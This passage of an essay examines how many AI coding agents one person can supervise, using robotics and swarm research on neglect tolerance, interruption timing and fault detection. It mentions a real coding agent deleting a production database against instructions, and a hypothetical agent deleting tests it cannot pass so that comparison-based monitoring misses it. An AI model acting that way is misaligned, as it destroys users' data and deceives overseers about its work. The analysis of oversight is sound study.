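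The operator then has to check what the drones report. A mission returned a median of 37 camera frames. In a typical mission, only 57% of the frames showed the fire in the wildfire scenario, and 68% did in the house-fire scenario. No people took part in the study, so it doesn't estimate how long the checking would take or how many errors an operator would catch. It also doesn't show that five drones produce five times as many frames as one, since all of them searched the same area. The checking load is worse with software agents because each extra agent usually produces extra work to check.

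In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) describes the same imbalance among software developers. Starting an agent takes a keystroke or a sentence, but someone has to check its output and combine it with the other agents' changes. He compares this to Amdahl's law, which limits how much parallel computing can speed up a task. If a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, adding parallel workers can't make the whole task more than five times as fast.

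This is the fan-out formula in another form. If an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of review, a fifth of the total work is also review that only the supervisor can do, and the fan-out is also five. A sixth agent adds unreviewed work without increasing the amount that gets reviewed.

Combining the agents' results can add further to the supervisor's work, because any two agents may produce results that conflict. Five agents form 10 pairs, and 20 agents form 190. Unless someone has divided the work well, the supervisor's effort can grow faster than the number of agents, as it does with robots that depend on each other.

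### Agents with unlike tasks

A single fan-out applies only if every agent has the same neglect tolerance and interaction time. A developer might instead have one agent renaming variables, another investigating a fault and a third redesigning a login system. Olsen and Goodrich's share, IT / (NT + IT), can still be calculated for each agent, and one person can keep up only if the shares total no more than 1.

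| Agent's task | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | Share of the supervisor's time | Fan-out if all agents were like this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables | 12 | 3 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Investigating a fault | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Redesigning a login system | 5 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | | **1.27** | |

These three agents would need about 76 minutes of attention every hour, so three are already too many. The mean of their fan-outs is exactly 3, which wrongly suggests that the supervisor has just enough time. Dropping the renaming agent, which has the easiest job, would still leave about 64 minutes of attention needed every hour, while dropping the redesign would leave 36. A limit on the number of agents doesn't account for this difference.

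Even a total below 1 doesn't guarantee that the supervisor can keep up. Suppose one agent can work alone for 2 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, while another can work for an hour and then needs a 20-minute review. Together they take only 58% of the supervisor's time. But during the long review, the first agent will be past its limit for 18 of the 20 minutes, unless the supervisor interrupts the review to help it and then has to work out where they left off. Crandall and colleagues' stricter test would detect this problem, because it checks whether each robot in a mixed team can be neglected long enough for the person to serve all the others.

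When tasks differ, the operator must also decide which agent to attend to first. Sycara reports two experiments in which people used robots to search for disaster victims and repaired the robots' faults. In one, where all the faults took about the same effort to repair, a panel listing every faulty robot worked better than a system that sent the operator to one robot at a time in the order the faults occurred. Both aids worked better than none.

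In the other experiment, some faults took much longer to fix than others. Sending operators to the quickest repair first got robots fixed about as well as the panel did, and both worked better than following the order in which faults occurred. But operators with the panel missed more victims and had a higher mental workload than those who followed either fixed order, evidently because they had to choose the next repair themselves. A "quickest first" rule would be risky for software agents, though, because the quickest approval might be for deleting a database.

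Nobody knows the neglect tolerance of a new task in advance, so the supervisor has to guess how long an agent can safely be left alone. Robot researchers can estimate it by running the same robot in many similar mazes, but a software task such as a login redesign may happen only once. A robot that gets stuck also usually stops, whereas an agent can continue confidently after its work is no longer useful. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a version of this problem in robots. A robot may be closing in on its target quickly while it heads into a dead end, so its current performance looks excellent even though its real progress is negative. For a software agent, the dead end may be a misunderstood requirement, which the supervisor can't detect by measuring activity.

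### How developers spend their attention

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, give the closest look at what interaction time consists of for software agents. They interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They found four kinds of oversight work:

- **A priori control** means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
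- **Co-planning** means agreeing on an approach with the agent and breaking the task into parts.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent work and stepping in.
- **Post hoc review** means checking and correcting the result.

The standard formula has no obvious place for control and planning, because both happen before the agent starts. But they take up the supervisor's time, so a supervisor who counts only review time will overestimate how many agents fit into an hour. Control and planning can also shorten the review, or lengthen neglect tolerance by making the agent less likely to go wrong.

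Dividing a task into small pieces involves a similar trade-off. Participants did it because small changes are easier to check, but it also means the developer has to review the agent's work more often. Take the task with 12 minutes of work and 3 of review, and suppose the developer needs an extra minute to recover the context at each visit. Done in one piece, the task has a fan-out of 12/4 + 1 = 4. Split into three equal pieces, each with 4 minutes of work and 1 of review, it has a fan-out of 4/2 + 1 = 3. The small pieces may still be worthwhile if they let the developer catch more mistakes.

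Participants rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never read an agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and quick. When developers suspected trouble, they often relied on rough signs such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting loses the whole run, and the formula does not count that loss.

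Participants discussed review more than any other work. After asking an agent to fix one fault, developers felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes, then makes two rounds of corrections that take 2 minutes each, and the developer spends 3 minutes on each of the three reviews. The agent has worked for 16 minutes and the developer for 9, so fan-out is 16/9 + 1, or about 2.8. With a single review and no corrections, it would be 12/3 + 1, or 5.

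To save time, developers checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One participant shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given the volume of code. But a shortcut that halves interaction time nearly doubles the calculated fan-out, even if the developer catches fewer mistakes.

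The standard also varied with the work. One developer read and approved every line of code in a larger system, while another was happy to let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Depending on the work, the same person could reasonably supervise two agents one day and ten the next.

The study did not measure how many agents anyone could supervise, and 12 of its 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews are over a year old, and agents now work on their own for longer. Longer runs should raise fan-out if reviews take no more time, but they usually produce more to review.

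Practitioners who give numbers give low ones. Osmani says most people can properly review the work of only a low single-digit number of agents. In an Irish Times column, the workplace adviser Brian Elliott says he has learnt to run no more than two or three, and calls the suggestion that engineers should use ten "a massive load cognitively". The column connects this with "AI brain fry", researchers' term for the mental overload of keeping track of fast and tireless agents. Participants in the ParallelPilot study used about three agents at once, even with a dashboard.

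These figures agree, but they are weak evidence for a fixed limit of three. Osmani and Elliott report their own experience, mostly with work that needs judgement, and the ParallelPilot participants had only six tickets to complete. None of these sources measured how many mistakes people missed as the number of agents rose, so they can't establish how many agents one person can supervise to an acceptable standard.

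### Automated checks and the limit on attention

One engineer supervised about 64 agents at the peak of the Bun port, far more than two or three. One objection to this way of counting is that tests and other automatic checks can approve most of the work. The supervisor then doesn't have to attend to each agent, and the number of agents per person may no longer matter.

In robotics, Sycara describes a system that chose the most informative still frames from robots' video, so that the operator did not have to watch it live. It reduced six 15-minute streams to ten frames that together showed 70% of the area the robots had covered. Operators made fewer errors with it and did not perform worse. The amount of video had been limiting them, rather than the number of robots, and Sycara concludes that they could take on more robots without being overloaded.

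The formula can account for such checks. The agents in the earlier example work for 12 minutes and need 3 minutes of review. One person can supervise five of them, which together finish 20 tasks an hour, and can read every result. If automatic checks approve 80% of the results, and an approved agent goes straight on to its next task, the average interaction time per task falls from 3 minutes to 0.6, so fan-out rises to 12/0.6 + 1 = 21. The 21 agents finish 100 tasks an hour, but only 20 of the results reach the supervisor, who does as much reviewing as before.

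Osmani recommends roughly this division, in which agents use tests or screenshots to prove that the routine 80% works and the person judges the rest. But the calculation is optimistic in several ways. Results that fail an automatic check are probably harder to review than average. If each takes 10 minutes instead of 3, the average interaction time is 2 minutes and fan-out is only 7.

The supervisor also loses track of what the agents are doing. Cummings and Mitchell tested a highly automated form of control in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. Delays from lost situation awareness still cut capacity by 36%, even though this form of control should have removed much of the waiting. The same percentage cut would reduce 21 agents to about 13.

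Wrong results that pass the checks are a more serious problem. With 21 agents, 80 results an hour pass without anyone reading them. If one in 40 of those is wrong, two errors an hour get through. A person who reads everything will also miss errors, and may well miss more than a good test suite would. But fan-out doesn't measure how many errors get through, so a check that approved everything would make it look unlimited.

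So the objection is right that a bare count of agents is a poor measure when automatic checks do most of the reviewing. It does not remove the limit on the supervisor's attention, which now applies to the number of decisions that reach the person each hour. That number needs to be read together with the rate at which wrong results get past the checks. (Orchestrators can reduce the decisions further, but the same two numbers would apply to them.)

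Again, checks can raise the limit further when the tasks are alike. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants argued that developers could stop reading code if the tests captured everything the software had to do, but that people would then have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them. In the Bun port, all the agents worked towards the same test suite, so the effort of making sure it could be trusted was spread over the whole project. A supervisor whose 20 agents have 20 unrelated tasks may need 20 sets of tests, and the work of reviewing them grows in proportion to the number of agents, just as reviewing the code did.

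## When is it better to leave agents alone?

The fan-out formula assumes that a machine does worse the longer its supervisor ignores it. Sycara points out that robot swarms can be an exception. They may do better if the operator lets them settle before giving the next command, an effect called neglect benevolence. Whether a supervisor should also wait before messaging software agents depends mostly on the message. In experiments on single agents, general warnings often did more harm than good, but agents missing part of their goal did much better once they received it.

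### Neglect that helps

A swarm can have both neglect tolerance and neglect benevolence. Its performance might improve for the first 20 seconds after a command, while the robots come to agree on a heading, but without another command they might run into a wall after two minutes. Neglect benevolence is a reason to wait out the 20 seconds before sending the next command, and neglect tolerance limits the wait to less than two minutes.

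A swarm needs the time because averaging brings the robots' headings together gradually. Suppose an operator tells four robots in a row to head for 90 degrees, but compass errors turn them to 60, 80, 100 and 120. After one round of averaging with their neighbours, the headings are 70, 80, 100 and 110. After two rounds they are 75, 83, 97 and 105, so the spread has fallen from 60 degrees to 30. If the operator now changes the command to 95 degrees, the same compass errors turn the robots to 65, 85, 105 and 125. The spread is 60 degrees again, and the averaging has to start over.

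### A delay that helped the swarm and hurt the mission

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied this with 21 people in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each person steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. The operator could stop the robots, give them a heading, or tell them to close up gaps and keep a minimum distance. Each robot received headings with its own random error, often tens of degrees, and averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds.

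Each participant completed three missions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm, and the display lagged the swarm by 10 seconds. The third had the same delays, but the display also predicted each robot's position from its speed and heading.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
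| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

(The connectivity score is zero when the swarm has split into separate groups, and it rises as the robots have more links to one another.)

With the delay, people tended to wait and see what a heading command had done before they gave another. They issued about a third fewer commands, the swarm had longer to settle after each one, and it stayed better connected, as neglect benevolence predicts. But people also found three fewer targets.

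The delay slowed people down, which helped the swarm hold together, but it also showed them an old picture, which made steering harder. The predictive display made up for much of the steering problem, while people still issued few commands. The number of targets then recovered to a level not significantly different from the missions without delay, but did not exceed it, even though the swarm was better connected. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show that operators should generally wait. To test waiting by itself, Walker and colleagues would have needed a condition in which people saw a live picture but still had to wait.

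How long to wait also depends on what the operator is waiting for. People who seldom used the spacing command let the robots agree on a heading more often. People who used it a lot kept the swarm together and covered more ground, but with larger errors in direction. Both groups found about the same number of targets. Agreeing on a heading and staying together interfered with each other, so no single waiting time could have been best for both.

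### The best moment to give a command

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the idea, proves that the property exists for a class of linear systems, and gives an algorithm for calculating the best time to issue a command. Linear systems include the averaging rule and anything that approaches its goal at a speed proportional to the distance left.

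Suppose a swarm is moving towards one goal when the operator decides on another. Let *T*(*s*) be the total time the swarm takes to reach the new goal if the operator waits for a time *s* before giving the command. Neglect benevolence exists if *T*(*s*) is less than *T*(0) for some *s* greater than zero, and the best moment is the *s* that makes *T*(*s*) smallest. (Time is only one possible measure of performance.)

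An invented example with a single number shows how waiting can save time. The state of a system starts at 10 and decays at rate 1 towards an old goal of −1, so that after a time *t* it is

*x*(*t*) = −1 + 11*e*^(−*t*)

The new goal is 0, and any state within 0.1 of it is good enough. After the operator switches goals, the state decays towards 0 at the same rate as before. If the operator switches at once, the state takes ln 100, or about 4.6 time units, to shrink from 10 to 0.1. If the operator waits until ln 10, or about 2.3, the state has already reached −1 + 11/10 = 0.1 on its way to the old goal of −1, which is close enough to the new goal.

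| Time of switch | State at the switch | Further time needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 3.42 | 4.42 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.59 | 3.59 |
| 2.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 1.51 | 4.51 |
| 4 | −0.80 | 2.08 | 6.08 |

Waiting works here because the old goal, −1, lies just beyond the new one, 0. The system slows down as it nears its goal, so it approaches 0 faster when heading for −1 than when heading for 0. An operator who switches too early loses part of this benefit. After about 2.5 time units, the system overshoots 0 and has to come back, and after ln 21, or about 3.04, waiting is worse than switching at once.

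In the target search, waiting helped because it gave random errors time to average out. This example has no errors, and waiting helps because the old command happens to move the system in a useful direction. If the old goal were 20 instead of −1, every moment of waiting would move the state further from 0. *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, a later paper by Li, Nam and colleagues, describes the property as proven for all linear systems whose rules stay constant over time, but that can't mean that waiting helps from every starting point and for every pair of goals.

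People can learn the timing to some extent. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, had people redirect a swarm from one shape to another and compared their timing with the calculated best. Participants learned to come close to the best timing, and displays could improve their performance by showing the quantities on which the robots were converging. Li and colleagues add that people's commands in that research almost always came too early, which is the safer mistake, at least in the invented example.

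### Software that helps with timing

If people give commands too early, software might choose the timing for them. Calculating the best time exactly is demanding, because it requires knowing how long the swarm would take to settle after commands given at many different moments. Hussein and colleagues suggest estimating it roughly from the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm is following its direction, and how well it is holding together.

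Li and colleagues tested an aid for planning a whole sequence of commands. Participants had to get ten simulated robots past obstacles by listing behaviours, such as "flock north" or "gather", and how long each should last. Eleven of the 21 participants had the option of entering just the durations and letting an algorithm pick the best behaviours to fill them. The aid made no significant difference to path length, and the two groups completed about the same share of maps (74.2% with the aid available, 76.6% without). Participants who had the aid used it for only about a quarter of their sequences. It took up to eight seconds to respond, and it sometimes sent the swarm to a spot near the goal but behind an obstacle. Participants also still had to choose the durations, which people find hard.

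Another approach is to limit how much an operator can do before the swarm has responded. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) simulated 100 robots that chose a site the way honeybees do, while an operator placed beacons to attract them. One group of participants could have eight beacons active at once, and another group only one. A third group had one beacon and software that limited its effect. After the beacon had drawn between one and five robots in a given direction, the software let no more go that way until robots returned with information.

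Rationing worked well with simulated operators. When one of them kept promoting whichever site its initial information rated best, the swarm chose the best site in 52% of runs with rationing and 33% to 34% without. With 36 real people, the ranking reversed. The swarm chose the best site in 50% of trials with rationing, 61% with one beacon and 69% with eight, although the overall effect of the operator's influence was not statistically significant. Without an operator, the swarm chose it 34% of the time.

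The people were evidently better at correcting themselves than the simulated operators, and rationing left them with too little influence to break a tie when the swarm had split between two similar sites. The best amount of influence also depended on what they knew. One beacon did best when the map was accurate (11 of 12 trials), and eight did best when the sites' values were mislabelled (also 11 of 12). Any tool that holds back a supervisor's messages to software agents until a "better" moment would need a similar test on real people, because tests with simulated supervisors could easily make it look better than it is.

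### Do software agents settle?

Neglect benevolence would carry over to AI software agents only if agents left alone after an instruction moved towards a state in which the next instruction works better, and if giving that next instruction too soon disturbed the movement.

A single agent sometimes behaves like this. If it is renaming a function across 30 files, the program is broken until the agent has changed the last one, and an agent given a new request at file 15 has to deal with both names. But an agent has no equivalent of the averaging rule to guarantee that it will reach a better state. *CANDID* (2026) describes software that detects when an agent operating a computer is repeating itself, and replaces the repeated action with a different one. The agent eventually succeeded in 34 tasks where the software had detected a loop, and 26 of those included at least one replacement. This doesn't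 prove that the replacements caused the successes, and many tasks failed despite them. Still, an agent in a loop is stable but no closer to its goal, so there is little reason to wait for it.

A population that works from a shared specification is closer to a swarm. Suppose 60 agents each read the specification when they begin a task, the tasks last 20 minutes, and the start times are evenly spread. A change to the specification then takes 20 minutes to reach all the agents. If the supervisor makes a second change after 10 minutes, five minutes later 15 agents are using the original version, 30 the second and 15 the third, and their results may be incompatible. If the supervisor waits the full 20 minutes, no more than two versions are ever in use at once.

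This may be the closest parallel to neglect benevolence among software agents, but it is an inference from how such a system would work, and the experiments on interruption have used single agents. Waiting also does harm if the second change corrects a mistake in the first, because every agent that starts during the wait does its task wrongly. A supervisor could avoid having to choose whether to wait by testing changes on a few agents first, or by making all the agents reread the specification at once.

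### Warnings in the middle of a task

The best evidence that interruption can disturb an agent comes from *The Intervention Paradox*, by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026). They trained a small language model as a critic to predict, after each step, whether an agent would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it put the risk of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Agents had up to 15 actions per task and received at most three interventions.

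The experiment tested four versions, combining both kinds of intervention with two ways of setting the critic's confidence. The table gives success rates on 100 questions that require several steps of research and on 202 simulated household tasks.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Left alone | Range over the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | Questions | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Questions | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
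| MiniMax-M2.1 | Questions | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Household | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | Household | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Household | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Simple accounting explains how an accurate critic can make things worse. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. Then

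change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

and intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on the household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula gives a gain of between four and five percentage points, close to the 4.7 that the pilot measured. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that failed only half its tasks would lose 22 points.

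These results resemble neglect benevolence in one respect. On the questions, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. After one rollback, the agent might abandon that answer, start an unnecessary search and trigger more interventions. For Qwen, a simple rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step reached 53%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual setting.

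But leaving Qwen alone was better still, at 57%. A rule that waits also intervenes less often, because many of the easy tasks are over by then, and intervening less could by itself explain the improvement. So the study shows that interruption can disturb an agent, but not that a later moment is a better time to interrupt.

Interruption also had limited potential. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the success rate on the questions would have risen by just 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. Both figures assume perfect judgement, but they suggest that it is better to put effort into finished work than into nudging an agent midway, as long as a failed run does no lasting damage.

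The interventions were crude, and a person who understood the problem could do better than a generic warning. But a more detailed warning doesn't always help. When the system replaced the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### New information in the middle of a task

The effect may differ when a message tells the agent something it needs to know. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) withheld or altered part of the request in each of 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or editing an online shop. Sixty percent of the way through each task, they sent an update that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail. They checked that the agent needed the update to get the right answer.

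With Claude Opus 4.5 and an added requirement, the update turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure. In the formula, *p* was 87%, *r* was 49% and *d* was under 5%, so an update would have been worth sending even if the agent had been failing only a tenth of its tasks. The update helped Mistral Large 3 less, rescuing 27 tasks and spoiling five. Agents that adapted usually did so within about ten actions.

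Most of the runs without an update were bound to fail because they lacked essential information. The comparison therefore shows that late information is better than none, but it doesn't measure how much the interruption itself hurt performance. Some harm is visible in the failures. In one case, the user specified a new starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times. In the failed run, the agent may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the map's search box, so it reported times for the wrong journey.

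Waiting may also make a change harder to absorb. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) altered mathematics and programming problems while models were working on them, and performance fell by up to 60% when the update came late. These models were reasoning about a problem rather than using tools over many steps, but the likely cause applies to agents too. The longer a model has worked on the old problem, the more of the text it is working from depends on assumptions that no longer hold.

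So the worst time for a warning was at the start, and the worst time for a change to the problem was near the end. The two findings are compatible. An early warning gives an agent with a correct answer a reason to doubt it and nothing to replace it with. A late change invalidates work that the agent has already done. (All these experiments used models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may handle both better.)

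### The cost of checking

A supervisor can cause problems just by checking on agents, even without sending them instructions. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a programming session in which an orchestrator had four other agents running. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. Its tool fetched a worker's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and did so again at a second check. All that text stayed in the orchestrator's working context for the rest of the session, where it competed with more useful information.

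When Garg asked the orchestrator to review its own decisions, it rated these checks as more wasteful than the work the four agents had duplicated. He had no measurements to confirm that ranking, and it comes from a single session. The case also differs from neglect benevolence, because the checks burdened the orchestrator and did not disturb the workers. He responded by banning status checks that the orchestrator could answer from what it already knew, and by banning it from fetching a full transcript to answer a simple question. A brief status message would have avoided most of the waste without reducing oversight.

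### When waiting lets mistakes build up

A strong argument against waiting to intervene is that an agent's errors stay in the text it reads at every later step. The agent may build on them, and so may other agents in the population. In a flock of robots, by contrast, random errors cancel out as the robots average their headings.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this mathematically for one agent and one supervisor. Mistakes occur at a baseline rate, and each one temporarily raises the rate of further mistakes. Suppose each mistake directly causes an average of 0.5 more. Each mistake that arises by itself then leads to an average total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 mistakes, including the original. If checking removes 60% of the knock-on effect, each mistake directly causes only 0.2 more, and the total falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25. The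 longer the supervisor waits after a first mistake, the more of the follow-on mistakes have already happened.

Yan and colleagues found some evidence that mistakes cluster. They fitted models to records of coding agents and tested them on 78 further sessions, which contained 52 mistakes. A model that accounted for earlier mistakes predicted later ones better than a matched model that did not. They found the same in 950 runs of a separate benchmark. They call these analyses exploratory, and the labels in the coding records are provisional. A difficult task could also produce several mistakes in a row without any of them causing the next.

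The other half of the argument, that a supervisor's checking weakens the chain, is an assumption of the model, and so are the costs. In the simulations, a learned policy that started with the AI in charge gave the human control for 0.9% of the time when the knock-on effect was half its standard strength, 46% at standard strength and 74% at one and a half times that. Control tended to return to the AI after a period without mistakes. The percentages apply only to the simulated project, but the pattern suggests a reasonable rule for supervisors, which is to check sooner and more closely after a recent mistake and ease off as time passes without another.

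### Advice, new goals and stops

What a delay costs depends on whether the supervisor is holding back advice, a change of goal or a stop.

**Advice** can often wait. It includes hints, general warnings and questions about progress, none of which change the agent's goal. If the agent usually succeeds and can't do lasting damage, the supervisor should generally let it finish and review the result. Advice is worth the interruption when the agent is likely to fail, for example because it is in a loop or has just made a mistake that later steps will rely on. Before turning on automatic warnings for everyone, a team can estimate *p*, *r* and *d* from a trial of 50 to 100 tasks, as Vasudev and colleagues recommend.

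**A change of goal** should normally go out as soon as the supervisor is sure of it, because work towards the old goal is likely to be wasted and may get in the way. The exception, as in the numerical example, is when pursuing the old goal moves the system towards the new one. If an agent is two minutes from finishing code that both versions of the task need, it is sensible to let it finish first. If the supervisor is still undecided, it is better to hold the message than to send three versions in ten minutes to agents that share a specification. After sending it, the supervisor should check that the agent has replaced its old assumptions in the files and forms it is working on, because an acknowledgement alone is weak evidence that it has. Restarting the agent with new instructions may be easier than checking.

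Operators should not wait for anything to settle before stopping an agent. Suppose an unnecessary stop loses an hour of work and a wrongly deleted database loses 10,000 hours. Stopping is then worthwhile if its chance of preventing the deletion is greater than 1 in 10,000. Yan and colleagues recount a real case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions that restricted changes. Their model does not support delaying a stop, because it covers gradual handovers and explicitly excludes emergency overrides.

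The swarm research gives no reason to delay stopping an agent. In the target search, a new heading scattered the robots because each one misread the direction and had to correct it by averaging. A command to switch off the motors contains no direction to misread, so each robot can obey it without agreeing with its neighbours. A software agent that halts halfway through moving data, however, may leave two incomplete copies. A pause that blocks further actions but keeps the agent's state and files intact reduces that risk and gives the supervisor as much time as needed to decide what to tell the agent next.

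## Can a failing agent be found by comparing it with the rest?

Robots in a swarm can detect faults in one another by comparing behaviour, and in simulations they caught most faults with few false alarms. The comparison works because the robots have the same job. Software agents often don't, so an agent that looks unusual may be doing unusual work well, and a harmful one may look like the rest. Comparing groups of similar runs avoids part of this problem. It has helped researchers discover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had specified in advance, but there is weaker evidence that it can identify single failing agents.

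### How robots find a faulty neighbour

Early swarm researchers hoped that having many robots would be enough to make a swarm tolerate faults. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* describes later work that found a few failures can disrupt the whole group. The worst cases involve a robot that is only partly broken and can still influence the others.

Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, developed a method in which the robots look for faults in each other. Each robot watches the neighbours within a metre of it and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one:

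- Has it had another robot within 15 cm for most of the past 10 seconds?
- Has it had another robot 15 to 30 cm away for most of that time?
- Has it covered more than 15% of the distance it could have covered at full speed?
- Does it change heading while moving more than 5% of the time?
- Does it do so when other robots are near?
- Does it do so when none are near?

The answers form a string of six ones and zeros. A robot keeping up with a flock might produce 111110, while one whose motors failed far from the flock might produce 000000. Because their sensors are noisy, the robots share their answers and go with the majority.

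Each robot then works out which strings are normal, using a simplified model of the immune system in which some cells attack and others restrain the attackers. If many robots show the same string, the restraining cells come to dominate and the string counts as normal, but if few show it, the attackers dominate and it counts as suspect. Nobody has to define normal behaviour in advance, and the definition changes when the whole swarm switches from flocking to gathering.

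A robot judges a neighbour abnormal only if the neighbour's string was suspect for most of the past 9 seconds. The robots then vote, and the swarm reaches a verdict once more than five have voted. A longer window would reduce false alarms but delay detection of real faults.

Tarapore and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated robots, one of which had a fault in its sensors or motors. The robots were gathering, spreading out, flocking or homing in on a landmark. For five of the seven faults, including dead motors, the swarm identified the faulty robot 89% of the time on average. The figure was 55% when the robot's proximity sensors registered nothing, and 32% when another sensor misjudged where its neighbours were. In swarms with no faulty robots, the method wrongly flagged robots 1% to 3% of the time. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019)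 later reported reliable detection on seven real robots in three tasks.

A robot that could not sense nearby obstacles still looked normal in a flock, because its neighbours moved out of its way. When a robot in a foraging task misjudged its neighbours' positions, the swarm identified it only 1% of the time, because robots didn't use the broken sensor while searching or returning to the nest.

Comparing software agents with one another could miss a failing agent in at least two cases, although this is an inference. If reviewing agents keep correcting a careless agent's work, the finished work may give no sign of a problem. An agent that has mistaken the live database for a test copy will look normal until it changes something there.

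Some of the false alarms also had a clear cause. In two of the flocking runs, between one and five robots started far from the others and wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they found the flock. These robots behaved abnormally but had no fault. The review *Resilient robot teams* (2022) raises the same concern about immune-inspired methods, because a robot on slippery ground or among obstacles may behave differently from the rest without being faulty.

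### Looking for trouble by eye

People seem to be poor at judging how much of a swarm has gone wrong. In *Is something amiss?*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2021) showed online participants 21 30-second simulations of a flock in which varying shares of the robots stopped following the consensus. Participants had to detect the problem, estimate its extent and say how confident they were. The share of stray robots affected their answers, but the researchers found no evidence of the steady relationship they had expected.

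*Detecting Swarm Degradation*, a replication by Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023), concluded that people are not competent at detecting or estimating this kind of degradation. A computer did better with the same sort of simulation, finding clusters in the robots' movements that correlated with the swarm's actual reliability. Both experiments concerned the flock as a whole, so they don't show how easily someone would notice a single robot that had stopped.

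Walker found that people can recognise a swarm's behaviour even when most of its robots are moving at random. This ability may be why they find it hard to judge how many robots are not following that behaviour.

A swarm can also look wrong and still perform well. *Is something amiss?* mentions a case in which the swarms with the highest share of stray robots collected the most targets, yet people were least willing to trust them.

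Finding the cause of a failure is harder still. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) asked people to detect degraded behaviour in a simulated rescue mission and decide whether faulty or malicious robots were causing it. People found both tasks difficult, and those who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate.

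### Unusual work and ordinary-looking harm

Tarapore's method works only if the robots are doing the same job, most of them are sound, and the features capture the fault. Some methods may not need a sound majority. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) reports a detector that performed well in simulation whatever the ratio of faulty robots. Agents that share a model might all share a fault, which is a separate problem. Even when nearly every software agent is sound, the agents can be doing different jobs or the features can miss the fault.

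Suppose a company has 100 agents working on its software and describes each one by four features.

| Agents | Edits files | Runs tests | Tests pass | Reads over 200 files | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 fixing faults | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Sound |
| 1 auditing security | No | No | No | Yes | Sound |
| 1 deleting the tests it can't pass | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Failing |
| 1 repeating a fix that doesn't work | Yes | Yes | No | No | Failing |

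Comparing the agents would flag the stuck agent, but also the auditor, which is working properly. It would miss the agent deleting tests, which matches the 97 sound agents on all four features. A fifth feature, "deletes tests", would expose that agent, but somebody would have to think of it first. The feature would also flag agents that were right to remove an outdated test.

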